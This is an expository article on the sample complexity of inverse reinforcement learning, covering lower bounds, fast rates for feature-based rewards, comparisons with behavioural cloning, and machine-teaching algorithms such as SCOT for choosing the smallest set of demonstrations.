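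In their proof, Komanduru and Honorio construct a large collection of problems that are hard to tell apart. Each has S states and two actions. The expert always takes the first action, which leads to every state with equal probability, and only the effects of the second action differ between problems. To define the problems, they spread points over a high-dimensional sphere and join neighbouring points into facets, like the triangles of a geodesic dome. Each facet defines one problem, and its centre gives the reward. The facets do not overlap, so a reward that explains the expert in one problem fails in all the others.

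Fano's inequality then limits how quickly any learner can identify the right problem. Telling a million equally likely problems apart takes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of information. If each sample supplies at most 0.01 units, a learner needs at least about 620 samples to be right half the time, whatever algorithm it uses. In Komanduru and Honorio's collection, the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of states, while each sample still supplies little information.

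The samples here are trajectories from which the learner estimates the transition probabilities. Recordings of the expert alone would be useless, because the expert takes the same action, with the same effects, in every problem. The learner has to see where the other action leads, so this bound, too, is about exploring the environment. Metelli and colleagues obtain the factor S in the brackets of their formula in much the same way, from a collection of problems in which each action the expert doesn't take makes some states slightly more likely to be reached and others less likely.

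### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often the learner has only recordings, and can neither query the expert nor explore. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) gave the first guarantees for recovering the compatible rewards in this case. The paper counts whole episodes, and measures error by the total value that a reward assigns to a chosen policy, averaged over the states that policy visits. A state that the policy rarely reaches therefore has little effect on the error, whereas in Metelli and colleagues' measure it counts as much as any other.

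When the dataset consists of the expert's own trajectories and the chosen policy is also the expert's, on the order of H³S · ln N/ε² episodes suffice. The term ln N grows with the number of candidate rewards the learner must get right. For all possible rewards, ln N is roughly S, so in the example with 100 states and 10 steps the count is about 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a list of 1,000 candidates, ln N is at most 6.9, so the count falls to about 690,000.

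If someone other than the expert generated the trajectories and the expert labelled the right actions, the number of demonstrations needed also grows with a coverage coefficient. This compares how often the chosen policy takes each action in each state with how often that action appears in the data. If the policy takes an action that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee fails. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but it grows with the smaller of S and A, while the upper bound grows with S. With 100 states and four actions, it is therefore unclear how much data is necessary.

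Recordings of a good expert contain little information about where bad actions lead. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each action's estimated reward, with a larger penalty for actions that appear less often in the data. With high probability, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true reward. If it is also accurate along one near-optimal policy, planning with it is safe, because no other policy's value will be overestimated. But an action that never appears in the data receives the maximum penalty, so a learner with only expert trajectories has a strong incentive to keep to what the expert did.

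Another response is to accept that the data don't fully determine the set of compatible rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a 2024 method that estimates an inner set, which contains only rewards that are certainly compatible, and an outer set, which contains every reward that could be compatible. These are the tightest such sets that anyone can learn from the data.

### Large state spaces

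All these counts grow with the number of states, S, so they are too large to be practical for a robot with camera images as input. Abbeel and Ng's count depends only on the number of features. In *How to Scale Inverse RL to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied linear Markov decision processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. They proved that estimating the full set still takes a number of expert samples at least proportional to S, even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner may query any state.

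The obstacle in this case is the expert's behaviour. The features describe the environment and the reward, but the learner may not be able to infer the expert's choice in one state from its choice in another. If the learner already knows the expert's policy, the number of exploration episodes is of the order of H⁵d/ε² · (d + ln(1/δ)), which does not depend on S.

Lazzati and colleagues avoid the problem by grading each reward on how far the expert's policy falls short of the best policy under that reward. Membership in the compatible set is all or nothing, so it does not separate rewards that nearly fit from those that are far off. In their example, an expert values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1, and eats the muffin. A reward that puts the cake 0.01 above the muffin and a reward that puts the soup far above both are incompatible with that choice, but the first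 is nearly right. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a reward and decides whether it is compatible enough. In linear problems, the amount of data it needs does not depend on the number of states, and it does not require knowledge of the expert's policy.

For problems without such structure, Lazzati and colleagues prove that grading rewards requires at least on the order of H³SA/ε² · (S + ln(1/δ)) episodes, and that CATY-IRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. Metelli and colleagues' bound has the same expression, but it counts single queries instead of episodes and uses a different measure of error.

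### Results from 2026

No algorithm can beat a lower bound on the problem it covers, so improvements have to come from different data or stronger assumptions. Villin and colleagues use a learner that cycles through several environments until it can estimate the reward reliably, then requests demonstrations where they would reduce its uncertainty most. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and its rate does not depend on how many environments are available. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators and proves that adding more shrinks the set of rewards consistent with all of them.

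Stronger assumptions about the reward and the expert also help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise follows a known model. It proves that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories.

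## How many are needed when the reward has few features

A reward with ten weights has far fewer unknowns than one with a separate number for every state, so it should take fewer demonstrations to learn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out how many in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Here n is the number of random demonstrations, all of the same fixed length, and d is again the number of known features. As in Cao and colleagues' model of noise, the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The learner knows the dynamics and the temperature β, so it only has to find the weights.

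### One state and two actions

In the smallest problem of this kind, an expert chooses once per episode between two actions and picks the better one with probability p. The only unknown is the difference in reward between the actions, which is β ln(p/(1 − p)) under this noise model. At β = 1, the difference is zero if the expert picks each action half the time, and 4.6 if the expert picks the better action 99% of the time.

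The learner counts how often the expert takes each action and puts the observed share into this formula. Near p = 0.5, a small mistake about p hardly matters, since moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04. Moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. For large n, the variance of the estimated gap is approximately

β² / (n · p(1 − p))

| Chance of the better action | Reward gap (β = 1) | Variance of the estimate | Observations for a standard error of 0.5 |
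|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 4/n | 16 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 11/n | 44 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 101/n | 404 |

Measuring the size of a strong preference therefore takes about 25 times as many observations as measuring the size of a very weak one. An expert with a gap of 4.6 takes the worse action about once in 100 choices, and an expert with a gap of 6 about once in 400, so it is hard to tell them apart from 100 observations. The first expert also has a 37% chance of never taking the worse action in 100 choices, which would make the estimated gap infinite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid infinite estimates by capping the size of the weights.

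The direction of a strong preference is much easier to learn than its strength. With p = 0.99, the majority of three observations points to the better action 99.97% of the time. With p = 0.6, a 95% chance of getting the direction right takes about 65 observations, but the gap is only 0.41, so a mistake loses little reward. A learner that only has to act well in this problem can stop long before it knows how strongly the expert prefers the better action.

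### The loss and its curvature

With several weights and several steps, the learner chooses the w that minimises

L(w) = V(w) − w · μ̂

where μ̂ is the average of each feature's total over the demonstrations. V(w) is the most that any policy could earn under the weights w, counting both reward and the bonus for randomness. The loss is low for weights under which the demonstrated behaviour comes close to the best available.

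The slope of the loss is the feature expectations of the best policy for w minus the demonstrated averages, so the two match at the minimum unless the cap on the weights prevents this. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also matches feature expectations, but this learner has a single best policy for each w because of the bonus for randomness. In the two-action case, the loss is β ln(1 + exp(w/β)) − w·p̂, where p̂ is the observed share of the better action. Its slope is zero when the model's predicted share equals p̂.

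The curvature of the loss measures how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights did. For two actions it is p(1 − p)/β, which at β = 1 is 0.25 for an indifferent expert and 0.0099 for one who is right 99% of the time. The loss is therefore nearly flat around a strong preference, and a wide range of gaps fits the demonstrations almost equally well.

For d weights, the curvature is a d-by-d matrix called the Hessian, H. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that H equals β times the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. If H is zero in some direction, demonstrations give no information about the weights in that direction. In ten-step episodes on white and grey cells, for example, no demonstration can reveal whether both weights have been raised or lowered by the same amount.

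The theorem measures error with these curvatures as weights:

(ŵ − w\*)ᵀ H (ŵ − w\*)

where ŵ is the learner's estimate. An error counts heavily if it would change behaviour and lightly if it would not. In the two-action case, this multiplies the variance β²/(n·p(1 − p)) by the curvature p(1 − p)/β. The result is β/n, whatever p is. The factor of 25 disappears because the larger error in a strong preference has a proportionally smaller effect on what the learner predicts.

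### The main theorem

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, once n is large enough, the weighted squared error is with probability 1 − δ at most of the order of

d\* · ln(1/δ) / n

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension d\* compares two quantities in every direction: how much the feature totals vary from one demonstration to the next, and how strongly the loss curves. In symbols it is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals. With two actions, Σ is p(1 − p) and H is p(1 − p)/β, so d\* = β. For d weights it is βd, provided that some weights reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly and the dynamics are deterministic. The number of states does not appear.

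The 1/n rate applies to the squared error. The error in a single weight shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

The improvement over earlier work is in the excess risk, which is the gap between the loss of the learned weights and the lowest possible loss, both averaged over everything the expert might do. Earlier guarantees, including Syed and Schapire's, shrank as 1/√n, so a tenfold reduction required 100 times as many demonstrations, while the new guarantee requires ten times as many. If the expert fits the model, the excess risk equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the learner's, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. For large n and deterministic dynamics, this divergence averages d/(2n).

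That figure allows a rough comparison with Abbeel and Ng's formula. With ten features, the divergence is below 9.2/n with 95% confidence. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on the difference in expected reward. About 460 demonstrations then keep the loss below 10% of the largest possible total, compared with about 12,000 under Abbeel and Ng's formula. For a limit of 1%, the counts are about 46,000 and 1.2 million. The counts from Pinsker's inequality depend on large-sample approximations and on knowing exactly how the expert errs, which Abbeel and Ng did not assume.

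### Why the proof works

The demonstrations affect the loss only through the averages μ̂. A small error in these averages adds a small linear term to the correct loss, which shifts the minimum by roughly the term's slope divided by the loss's curvature. In the two-action case, an error of p̂ − p in the observed share shifts the estimated gap by about β(p̂ − p)/(p(1 − p)), which gives the variance in the table.

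The excess risk is at most the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the feature averages. Both errors shrink as 1/√n, so their product shrinks as 1/n. A proof that used the largest allowed size of the weights instead of their error would give a bound of only 1/√n, because that size doesn't shrink.

This argument fails if the loss flattens between the true weights and the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rule that out by proving that the curvature changes gradually, a property called pseudo-self-concordance. With two actions, changing the gap by β changes the curvature by a factor of at most 2.72. At β = 1, reducing the gap from 4.6 to 3.6 multiplies the curvature by 2.63.

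The minimum n ensures that the estimate is close enough to the true weights for this to help. With the constants from the proof, the minimum for 95% confidence in the two-action case is about 300 observations at p = 0.5 and 7,500 at p = 0.99. A second version of the theorem has no minimum, but its bound contains extra factors that grow with the cap on the weights and shrink as the temperature rises.

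Above the minimum, the guarantee is fairly realistic by the standards of this field. With 10,000 observations at p = 0.99, it limits the error in the gap to 0.70, while the variance formula puts 95% of errors within 0.20. The guarantee would need about 12 times as many observations to limit the error to 0.20, a much smaller discrepancy than those in the worst-case bounds.

### What the theorem assumes, and whether a better method could exist

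The theorem requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features whose totals are bounded. The weights must also be identifiable, meaning that the loss is curved in every direction. When the loss is flat in some directions, as with the ten-step episodes on white and grey cells, the learner can drop those directions and apply the theorem to the rest. In that example, it would learn the difference between the two colours but not their common level. Unlike Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's own 2024 result on recovering weights, the theorem does not require the demonstrations to cover every state. If no weights reproduce the expert, the theorem describes how fast the learner approaches the best-fitting ones.

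Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no other method can improve on this rate. For any method and any large enough n, some true weights lead to a weighted squared error of at least the order of βd/n with probability at least one half. This holds even if the learner already knows the weights to within a small neighbourhood. Like Komanduru and Honorio's proof, theirs uses Fano's inequality, with at least 8^d candidate weights packed closely together. The bound's constant is about 0.00014, so the result confirms how the number of demonstrations must grow but gives little idea of how many a given problem needs.

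The lower bound assumes an expert who fits the model. It matches the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the dynamics are also deterministic, because d\* is guaranteed to equal βd only in that case.

### When the environment adds chance

Suppose one action wins a prize 75% of the time and the other wins it 25% of the time, and the prize is the only feature. An expert who barely cares about the prize takes each action about half the time. The number of prizes then varies mostly through luck, and d\* is 4β instead of β. For an expert who takes the first action 90% of the time, d\* is 9.3β. The learner matches the average number of prizes, so a lucky run raises its estimate of how much the expert wants prizes, and it needs more demonstrations to average out the luck.

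Maximum likelihood instead chooses the weights that make the expert's recorded actions most probable. In the prize example, this method uses only which action the expert took, not whether the action won the prize. It needs a quarter as many demonstrations for the indifferent expert. In general, its effective dimension corresponds to βd even when the dynamics are random, so it should close the gap between the two bounds.

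The two methods are the same when both the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic. The six-cell grid has five possible starts, so it does not strictly qualify, but the methods are still the same there if the learner takes the observed starts as given.

The matching loss L(w) is always convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a separate valley. When transitions are random, the maximum-likelihood loss may not be convex. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two steps, two states, two weights and a single recorded trajectory, where this loss is 1.29 at one setting of the weights, 1.48 at another, and 1.64 halfway between them. A search that only moves downhill on this loss is therefore not guaranteed to find the best weights.

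Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the maximum-likelihood learner's trajectories approach the expert's at a rate of about d/n under any dynamics, if the expert fits the model. But their result assumes the learner has found the minimum, and it does not bound the error in the weights. No one has yet settled whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast to compute under random transitions, even for small problems with finitely many states.

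### When copying needs more demonstrations

Behavioural cloning does not require knowing the dynamics, so choosing between the two methods depends partly on what learning a reward saves in exchange. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning that picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. They prove that the distance between the expert's trajectories and the copy's also shrinks as 1/n, with a numerator that depends on how many policies the learner has to consider. They measure this with the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds the KL divergence.

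| What the learner fits | Numerator, ignoring constants and logarithms | With 10 features, 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A reward with d features, under deterministic dynamics | d | 10 |
| A policy whose log-probabilities depend on d features | d | 10 |
| Any noisy policy that is the same at every step | states × actions | 400 |
| Any noisy policy that may change from step to step | steps × states × actions | 4,000 |

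If the expert pursues a reward with ten features but the learner knows nothing about the form of the policy, these guarantees suggest that cloning needs about 40 to 400 times as many demonstrations as inverse reinforcement learning. The larger figure often applies to episodes of fixed length, because the best behaviour changes as the end approaches. With two steps left, an expert may take a small reward nearby, even if it would have set out earlier for a larger one three steps away. The same ten weights account for both choices, but a cloned policy has to learn each separately.

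Reward learning's advantage disappears when the policy is simple. With one state and two actions, cloning estimates the probability p of choosing one action, reward learning estimates the gap between the two actions' rewards, and each determines the other. More generally, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that cloning is equivalent to reward learning with rewards of the form β log π(a|s), where π is the cloned policy. Any saving in demonstrations comes from having a smaller set of candidates, and a driver who follows a simple braking rule may be easier to describe by the rule than by a reward. If no reward in the learner's class produces that rule, reward learning will not converge to it however many demonstrations there are.

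*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) includes an experiment that varies the complexity of the expert's policy while keeping the task the same. The paper's algorithm, SPOIL, assumes that Q-values are weighted sums of known features. The first expert was a noisy optimal policy with one parameter per feature. The second was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate the first, so it behaved similarly but belonged to a much larger class of policies. Cloning did much worse than SPOIL when it had to fit the neural network. SPOIL's guarantee does not depend on the class of the expert's policy.

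Long episodes are a weaker reason to learn a reward than they seem. Although cloning errors can compound, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations need not grow with episode length if the policy shares its parameters across steps, the policy class contains the expert, and the total reward has a fixed range. When they cloned experts on a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not significantly increase the reward lost. Longer sequences did increase it on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because they required a more complex network.

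Knowing the dynamics sometimes helps cloning too. Foster and colleagues cite a result by Nived Rajaraman and colleagues for policies that may change at every step. In that setting, knowing the dynamics reduces the number of demonstrations needed from growing with the square of the episode length to growing with its power of 1.5, a factor of ten for 100 steps. But Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with only two candidate policies in which knowing the dynamics does not improve the rate. Reward learning has a clearer advantage when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. A 2025 result by Max Simchowitz and colleagues, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour discuss, shows that errors can grow exponentially with episode length for a broad class of cloning methods. A learner that plans with the dynamics avoids this if the true reward is in the class of rewards it considers and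 it can estimate the expert's average rewards accurately.

With a noisy expert, the reward lost by copying shrinks only as 1/√n, even though the distance between trajectory distributions shrinks as 1/n. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general. In the two-action case, a copy takes the better action with probability p̂ instead of p, so its average reward differs from the expert's by the gap times p − p̂. A learner that has recovered the reward can instead plan without the noise and always take the better action, which loses nothing once it has the direction right. (With a single choice, a cloned policy could do this as well, by always taking its likeliest action. Over several steps, the likeliest action may be one that only makes sense for an expert who expects to slip later.)

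Ranking policies in the expert's environment may not require the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, when the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed, any reward that fits the expert's choice probabilities gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The logarithm of a perfectly cloned policy is one such reward.

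## Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a reward

Many random demonstrations add nothing to what the learner already knows. Someone who knows the reward can leave those out and show only demonstrations that rule out wrong rewards. Brown and Niekum turn this into an optimisation problem. The teacher knows the true weights w\* and the dynamics, and looks for the set of demonstrations D that solves

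minimise |D|, subject to policy loss ≤ ε

With ε = 0, the learner has to do exactly as well as the expert, but it doesn't have to recover w\* itself. This kind of problem is known as machine teaching because it reverses machine learning. The teacher starts from the desired result and works out the data that will produce it.

Demonstrations are useful even when the teacher can write down w\*, because not every learner can use a list of numbers the way a machine can. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses behavioural equivalence classes to choose demonstrations that teach people how a robot will behave. The smallest set is also a benchmark for learners that request their own demonstrations.

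### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992; journal version 1995), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked the same question about classification, where a learner has to pick the right rule from a known class of rules. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that needs the most examples.

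The definition requires every learner whose guess fits the examples to end up with the right rule. Otherwise, the teacher and the learner could agree on a code, such as showing the seventh example to mean "rule 7", and one example would always be enough.

Suppose the rule is a rectangle on a grid of points, and the learner must predict which points lie inside it. Six examples are enough, however large the grid is: two opposite corners of the rectangle and one point just outside each side. In d dimensions, 2 + 2d examples are enough.

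Other simple rules are much harder to teach. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, one rule that accepts all of them, and 1,000 rules that each reject a different object. One example, the rejected object, is enough to teach any rule that has an exception. Teaching the rule without exceptions takes all 1,000 examples, because each one eliminates only one alternative. Similarly, if every cell of a grid had its own feature in the reward, a teacher might need very many demonstrations to show that the expert doesn't especially dislike any cell.

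Goldman and Kearns proved that finding the shortest teaching sequence is equivalent to set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The items are the wrong rules, and each example corresponds to the set of wrong rules it eliminates. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the minimum. A greedy method, which keeps choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

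### Shrinking the volume of compatible rewards

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gives a greedy algorithm for choosing demonstrations. At each step, it adds the demonstration that most shrinks the behavioural equivalence class, which is the set of reward weights under which all the chosen demonstrations are optimal. Reward weights vary continuously, so the algorithm can't list the members of this set. It estimates the set's size by sampling random points from a cube of possible weights and calculating the share that falls inside the set.

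The motivating example is an agent that prefers to reach its target along shaded roads. From one starting point, it must choose between a shaded road and a plausible alternative, so its route reveals this preference. From another, its route reveals only a preference about road length, and from a third it reveals nothing. The algorithm finds the informative starting points automatically. In a task where dark terrain carries a larger penalty than light terrain, it picked a single start from which the long light route was only slightly better than the short dark one.

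On the six-cell grid, the inequalities from each possible start leave the following shares of all weights between −1 and 1.

| Start of the trajectory | What it establishes about the weights | Share of weights left |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | White is at most 0 | 50% |
| Grey cell | White is at most 0, and grey at most 0.1 × white | 24% |
| Bottom middle | White is at most 0, and grey at most white | 12.5% |
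| Bottom right | White is at most 0, and grey at most white | 12.5% |
| Top right | White is at most 0, and grey at most 2.54 × white | 4.9% |

The algorithm would choose the top right and then add nothing else. That is correct here, but Brown and Niekum found that minimising volume, which they call Uncertainty Volume Minimization (UVM), fails in harder problems.

One fault is that volume is hard to estimate when there are many features. A region that confines each of eight weights to a tenth of its range fills one hundred-millionth of the cube. There is about a 90% chance that ten million random points would all miss it, and the algorithm would then treat teaching as complete. Calculating the volume exactly also becomes intractable as the number of weights grows.

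The other fault is that the algorithm can stop too early, even with perfect estimates. Suppose white and grey cells cost the same, so that from the bottom middle the expert is indifferent between going left and going up. If the teacher demonstrates both moves, the learner can infer that the two weights are equal. Suppose there is also a blue cell that no demonstration has involved. Its weight could still be almost anything, but the algorithm stops because the compatible weights form a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, which has no volume. Brown and Niekum give an example in which it stops before showing what to do from one of the starting cells or providing any evidence about how red cells compare with grey ones.

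The right target volume is also unclear. On the six-cell grid, the policy's equivalence class fills 4.9% of the square, so a teacher aiming for 1% would never reach it. In Cakmak and Lopes's four navigation tasks, the best demonstrations left 16% of the weights in one task and 0.06% in another. No single threshold could suit both, and neither figure measures how much reward the learner would lose.

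### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's alternative, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), uses half-spaces instead of volumes. A finite number of half-spaces bound the policy's behavioural equivalence class, and the teacher treats them as the items to cover. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Find the best policy for w\*, and calculate the feature expectations of every action in every state, assuming that the agent follows this policy afterwards.
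2. Write down the inequality for each comparison between the expert's action and an alternative.
3. Remove every inequality that the others imply.
4. Generate a trajectory from each possible start, and record which of the remaining inequalities it supplies. If the policy includes random choices, generate several from each start.
5. Choose the trajectory that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

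On the six-cell grid, the expert chooses an action in five cells and passes up three alternatives in each, which gives 15 inequalities. Twelve of them reduce to the same condition, that the reward for white is at most 0. The other three cap the reward for grey at 0.1, 1 and 2.54 times the reward for white.

Step 3 leaves out each inequality in turn and uses linear programming to check whether weights that satisfy the rest could violate it. The limits of 1 × white and 0.1 × white can be dropped, because when white is negative, any weights that meet the 2.54 limit also meet these two. The 2.54 limit has to stay, because without it the weights (−1, −1) would pass, and the inequality on white has to stay too. The two remaining inequalities bound the wedge of rewards that fit the expert's policy.

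A trajectory from the top right supplies both inequalities, so the algorithm selects it and stops after one demonstration. A trajectory from any other cell supplies only the inequality on white. A learner that saw only the trajectory from the bottom right could still settle on weights of (−1, −2), under which the best route from the top right goes straight through the grey cell. Without step 3, the algorithm would have kept the 0.1 limit on its list and needed a second trajectory, from the grey cell, to cover this redundant inequality.

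Step 1 contains the only difficult planning problem. A brute-force search would have to run an IRL algorithm on every possible set of demonstrations. That means 32 sets for the five starts on this grid, but about 2 × 10²⁴ for 81 starts.

The method is less reliable when each demonstration is a single state-action pair. In theory, the move down from the top right is enough to give both inequalities, because comparing it with bumping into the wall shows that white cells are worth at most 0. But that comparison assumes the expert will go on to end the episode, which a learner that has seen only this one move cannot know. If white cells were worth +1 and grey cells −1, moving down and then staying on white cells forever would be just as good as staying put. The full trajectory removes this ambiguity because it ends in the terminal cell.

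### The comparison on 9×9 grids

Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9×9 grids, each with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. After each algorithm chose its set, an IRL method found the reward that made those pairs most probable, and Brown and Niekum measured how well the resulting policy did under the true reward. They also tested SCOT without step 3, and pairs drawn at random from the expert's policy.

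| Method | Pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM, 10,000 points | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44% | 248 s |
| UVM, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31% | 568 s |
| UVM, 1 million points | 6.65 | 1.076 | 20% | 1,621 s |
| UVM, 10 million points | 8.45 | 0.555 | 19% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
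| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10% | – |

Minimising volume produced smaller sets, but they were too small to teach the task. Adding more points helped only slowly, and the best run took nearly three hours per grid and still left a policy loss of 0.555. SCOT took about a second and almost eliminated the loss. Without step 3, SCOT needed 67 pairs on a grid of 81 cells, which is close to demonstrating the whole policy.

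The set of random pairs was the same size as SCOT's. The learner trained on it chose the wrong action in 10% of states but lost only 0.015, so most of those mistakes must have done little harm. Brown and Niekum tested only one sample size, so the table doesn't show how many random pairs would have matched SCOT's accuracy.

A separate test on 6×6 grids removed the problem of ties by giving the teacher a policy with no random choices. UVM still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew, which a correct method should do.

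### How close the greedy choice comes to the minimum

Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, this seems to mean that SCOT never uses more than 1/0.63, or 1.58, times as many as necessary. The ratio belongs to a different problem. Feige, in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, lists the two side by side:

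| Problem | What the greedy method guarantees |
|---|---|
| Cover as many items as possible with a fixed number of sets | At least 63% of the best possible coverage |
| Cover all n items with as few sets as possible | At most about ln n times the minimum number of sets |

SCOT continues until it has covered every inequality, so the logarithmic guarantee applies rather than the 63% one. For example, suppose 30 inequalities matter, arranged in two rows of 15. Two of the available trajectories cover one row each, so a perfect teacher needs two demonstrations. Four other trajectories cover 16, 8, 4 and 2 inequalities, drawn equally from both rows and without overlap. The greedy method starts with the trajectory that covers 16, since a full row is only 15. That leaves seven uncovered in each row, so it next picks the trajectory that covers eight, then those that cover four and two. After two demonstrations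 it has covered 24 of the 30 inequalities, well above 63%, but it needs four to cover them all, twice the minimum.

No other efficient algorithm would do much better than the greedy method on set cover in general. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) traces the proofs that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio of c ln n for any c below 1 unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Particular teaching problems may still be easier.

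Cakmak and Lopes state a similar guarantee for volume, which needs a similar correction. They score a set of demonstrations by minus the share of weights that remain, and conclude that the greedy set scores at least 63% of the best set's score. If the best set leaves 10% of the weights, the greedy set would then leave at most 6.3%, which is impossible because it can't do better than the best set. The argument works for the share of weights removed. If the best set of a given size removes 90%, the greedy set of that size removes at least 57%.

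The logarithmic bound can be quite tight when each demonstration is short. In *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023) prove that finding the smallest teaching set is also NP-hard for a learner that copies actions using weighted features, without inferring a reward. Showing this learner one action in one state gives |A| − 1 comparisons, where |A| is the number of actions, so the greedy method's ratio depends on the logarithm of |A| − 1 and not on the total number of constraints.

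The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the 9×9 experiment. With four actions, each pair supplies at most three inequalities, so by the standard analysis the greedy method selects at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, times as many pairs as the smallest possible set. Since SCOT selected 17.16 pairs, covering every inequality required at least 9.4 pairs on average. The best volume run stopped at 8.45.

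Good features can make the minimum very small. In one of Bharti and colleagues' examples, a board has six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The rule is to take the diamond with the most edges, or the rightmost of these in a tie. The board has 15,624 states, but the learner's only features are the slot number and the number of edges, so two demonstrations teach the rule. In one, the expert takes a diamond from slot 1 instead of a diamond with one fewer edge from slot 6, which shows that one extra edge outweighs a difference of five slots. In the other, the expert breaks a tie by going right, which shows that the slot weight is positive.

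### Why random demonstrations can take so much longer

Suppose that a reward has five inequalities that matter, a to e, and that the expert produces four kinds of trajectory equally often.

| Trajectory | Inequalities it supplies |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | c, d |
| 3 | d, e |
| 4 | d |

A teacher needs two demonstrations, trajectories 1 and 3. SCOT finds them because trajectory 1 supplies the most inequalities and trajectory 3 supplies the two still missing. A learner that watches random demonstrations needs the same two trajectories, because only trajectory 1 supplies a and only trajectory 3 supplies e. Half of all draws produce one of these trajectories, so the learner needs on average two draws to see one and four more to see the other, for a total of six. It needs 13 draws to be 95% sure of seeing both.

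The ratio of six to two depends on how often each trajectory turns up. If trajectory 3 turned up once in 100 draws, and trajectory 1 still turned up once in four, the learner would need about 100 demonstrations on average. If trajectory 3 turned up once in 10,000 draws, the learner would need about 10,000, but the teacher would still need only two. In general, a situation that arises with probability p takes about 1/p draws to appear, so the rarest situation that matters largely determines how many random demonstrations a learner needs. Because p can be arbitrarily small, there is no limit to how many demonstrations a teacher can save.

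When a learner needs to see k situations, each with a probability of at least p, ln(k/δ)/p random demonstrations are enough with probability 1 − δ. Lazzati and Metelli use the same calculation for covering every state, but here it counts only the situations that supply a missing inequality. The six-cell grid has one such situation, a start at the top right, with p = 0.2. Fifteen demonstrations therefore give 95% confidence, compared with 24 for seeing every starting cell.

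The same gap appears when a preference is a single threshold, such as the longest detour an expert will make to avoid a grey cell. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares three ways of learning a threshold on a line. With random examples, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. A learner that picks its own examples can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about ten. A teacher needs two, one just on each side of the threshold.

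In Cakmak and Lopes's experiments, all the demonstrations followed the best policy, and only the starting points differed. To reach similar performance, learners given random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations as learners given selected ones in two of the tasks, and about eight times as many in the other two. These ratios come from two small maps with three features each, and they would change with the share of starting points that force the demonstrator to make a choice that reveals something about the reward.

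For the 9×9 grids, the ratio would be much larger by the waiting-time formula. If each of SCOT's 17 pairs were irreplaceable, and each random pair were equally likely to come from any of the 81 cells, collecting all 17 would take about 280 draws. That estimate is probably too high, since several pairs may supply the same inequality. The policy loss had already fallen to 0.015 after 20 random draws, which gave the 17.7 distinct pairs in the table.

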